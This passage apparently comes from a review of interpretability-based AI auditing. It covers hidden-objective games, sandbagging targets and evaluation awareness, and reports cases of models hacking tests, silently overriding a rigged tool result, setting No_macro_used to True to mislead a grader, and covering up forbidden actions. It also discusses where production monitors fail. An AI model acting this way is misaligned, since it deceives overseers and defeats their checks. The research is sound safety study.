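Finally, agents can have the evidence but fail to form the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the behavior, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It didn't acquire a false belief, so the explanation wasn't misleading. This failure is closest to the mismatch that Bove and colleagues describe, in which an explanation has the wrong form for the user's question. With the increasingly peppy model, the agent did acquire a false belief. It read an accurate summary of the model's rising enthusiasm and wrongly concluded that the model was sycophantic.

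More faithful tools would fix the false confessions but probably not the other problems. A stronger agent might help more, and the researchers expect the choice of scaffolding (the software that controls how the agent uses a tool) to matter less as agents improve.

### Games with human teams

The first auditors in these games were people. *AuditBench* describes two earlier experiments. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, teams had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and access to the models' outputs alone was not enough.

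Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Four teams are also too few to measure precisely how much a tool helps. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with AI agents and used the model from Marks and colleagues as the target. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents describing the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was mostly a complicated way to search the training data for text that revealed the objective.

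### An agent with a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA, which describes activations in words, could work without that data. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden objective. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper that lists 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. For example, reward models supposedly favor recipes with chocolate and penalize advice to see a doctor. The model was then trained to act on 47 of these biases and hide the reason.

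The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the earlier experiment. To succeed, the auditor had to discover that the target had learned its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Finding a habit, such as the one involving chocolate, was not enough. The researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text that contained none of the synthetic documents.

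In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply, and ran the NLA over that reply. Some of the NLA's descriptions identified the behavior as an example of known reward model biases. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the target's training data, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

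This is a clear improvement on a low baseline. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 72–80% of the time with an NLA, compared with at most 26% without one. The auditor would still have to pick out the correct report from mostly wrong ones.

Several features of the experiment favored the NLA. The researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

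The NLA also began as a copy of the target, so its weights contained whatever the target had learned from the documents. It could have decoded only a chocolate recipe from the activation and added the link to reward models from its own weights. An auditor could still win the game with that explanation, but it would be weaker evidence that the target was representing reward models at the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out the target's latent knowledge.

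The researchers also changed the scoring because they found that the earlier grading instructions gave too little credit for evidence from internals. They added a clause and adjusted the grader until it agreed with two of them on 22 reports. The change is reasonable, since an agent without the training data has no other way to prove its conclusion, but it favors the kind of evidence that NLAs produce. Agents with SAEs could earn the same credit, but they showed no reliable gain in any setting.

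NLAs raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, but didn't help agents that could search only the early training data. That data contained the documents, and a search for "reward model" found the invented paper almost at once. These agents did better than the ones with all the data, which tended to assume that the problem came from later training and looked mainly there. NLAs helped agents connect a habit they had already seen to the common cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

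### Findings from real audits

Anthropic has used NLAs in pre-release audits of models, where nobody has deliberately trained in a behavior for the auditors to find. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker even before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

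They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model used it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. This suggested that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language, which would have taught the model to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

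The vodka edit and the training data are evidence independent of the NLA, so the finding doesn't depend on the NLA's descriptions being accurate. The strongest further test would be to retrain the model without the faulty examples and see whether the switching stops.

The second finding concerns tool results that Opus 4.6 ignored. Automated tests had already shown that it sometimes did this when a result was surprising. In one example, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer.

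To check this, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active on the original problem, contributed more to the output than a feature for 92 that was active on the tool's result. This supports the account of where the answer came from.

The attribution graph doesn't test whether the model meant to deceive the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to hide it, because the NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The lack of any mention at earlier tokens is weak evidence, since NLA descriptions can omit things.

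In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to True. The descriptions mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, though the model had written nothing of the kind. The researchers studied this kind of awareness of graders in the experiment with odd and even numbers, where editing the description changed Opus 4.6's answers. The behavior in that experiment depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

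### Checking whether a model suspects a test

Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly.

For each transcript, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of the model's reply. A grader counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. The grader agreed with two of the researchers 97% of the time on 186 descriptions they had graded by hand.

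**Tests and real use.** The first comparison covered 16 evaluations and several kinds of ordinary use. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) of programming work at Anthropic, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this as the background rate and looked for evaluations above 5%. They found ten, including seven in which the model never mentioned a test. One of these, which checks whether a model takes destructive actions while coding, had a rate of 16%.

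The 5% threshold is low for this method. If the method wrongly flagged only one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would have at least one false flag among their 50 descriptions. Two cases out of 50 also gives only a rough estimate of the background rate, which could plausibly be as high as 14%. The higher rates are more convincing, especially since the rate for ordinary conversations on Claude's website was below 1%.

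**Steering.** For the second change, they computed a direction from the difference between activations on a prompt that mentioned a test and on a similar one that didn't. Adding this direction made the descriptions mention tests more often on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced these mentions. The increase is not very informative, because the researchers had added the idea of a test to the activations. The decrease is more informative, because it shows that the original mentions depended on something in the activations that also distinguishes the two prompts.

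The third change, mentioned earlier, was to rewrite the test prompts in 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The rate of awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

Together, these results show that the descriptions track something related to tests, but they don't rule out Šekrst and Geld's objection that this may be only the formatting. Some descriptions do little more than name the benchmark, for example by saying that the text is consistent with SWE-bench's format.

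The rates aren't calibrated either. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks a test is 20% likely, and counting a detection on any one of 50 tokens is an arbitrary rule. In the blackmail test, the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because the randomly chosen tokens usually missed the short passage where it did so. But even descriptions of tokens right beside that passage didn't mention a test. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test.

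Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA to asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. The question might prompt the model to put together clues it hadn't considered while acting, and a deceptive model might lie. They accept that a linear probe could also work.

### Why would tools work better on planted behavior?

Karvonen and colleagues found that activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not help agents predict the causes of natural behavior. In *AuditBench*, however, the activation oracle was among the best of the tools that use internals and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, is therefore too broad when it cites Karvonen and colleagues' result and reports that current tools of this kind give agents no clear gains.

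One explanation is that planting a behavior leaves unusually clear traces. *AuditBench* cites work by Minder and colleagues showing that training on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. This would explain how an SAE could reveal a bias about AI regulation from unrelated prompts. Researchers had trained the NLA's target on documents that explicitly named its hidden motive. By contrast, no one had trained Gemma on a description of its mistake when it misread a function because of the parameter names. Karvonen and colleagues note that tool results can vary a lot with how researchers train the target, and that it is unclear whether the gains carry over to natural behavior.

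The agents in the two kinds of experiment also need different things from a tool. An *AuditBench* agent needs a subject to investigate, and a list of features that includes AI regulation gives it one. Karvonen and colleagues' agents already had the conversation, so a tool that named a subject helped little unless it also showed what caused what. The *AuditBench* agent turned its clues into answers by experimenting on the target, which Karvonen and colleagues' agents couldn't do.

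*AuditBench* gives little support to the usual argument for tools that use model internals, which is that they matter most when a model conceals what it is doing and the transcript reveals little. These tools helped most on targets that confessed relatively easily, and made results worse on those with the stricter training against confession. The survey's expectation that a capable agent with many tools would make deception hard to hide is still a prediction.

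The language-switching case shows that an NLA can help explain a natural behavior. It doesn't measure how much NLAs help, because no second team investigated the same problem without an NLA, and there is no count of the leads from NLAs that were unproductive.

*AuditBench* contained a fault that nobody had planted, which the researchers found without using internals. They had an AI model read 11,060 of the agent's transcripts and look for unplanted behavior. In about 20% of them, the target finished its reply and then wrote a made-up message from the user. Nearly all the cases came from models trained with KTO, because an average of 11% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the worst model's rate fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%.

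A fairer comparison would have agents investigate natural behaviors whose causes researchers have already established by experiment. All the agents would be free to question the target, and half would also have an NLA. This would separate the effect of planting a behavior from the effect of asking a different question.

### From audits to monitors

Developers have changed their interpretability research without waiting for that experiment. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving practical safety problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favors work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to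 cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of these incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Monitoring is harder than auditing because a monitor has to cover far more text and usually can't stop to run follow-up experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of conversations would also raise 10,000 false alarms per million conversations.

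The UK AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Anthropic's team does not yet consider its own monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The blackmail test supports this caution because it shows that a monitor can miss a suspicion the model has written down, so a monitor that flags nothing doesn't rule out hidden behavior.
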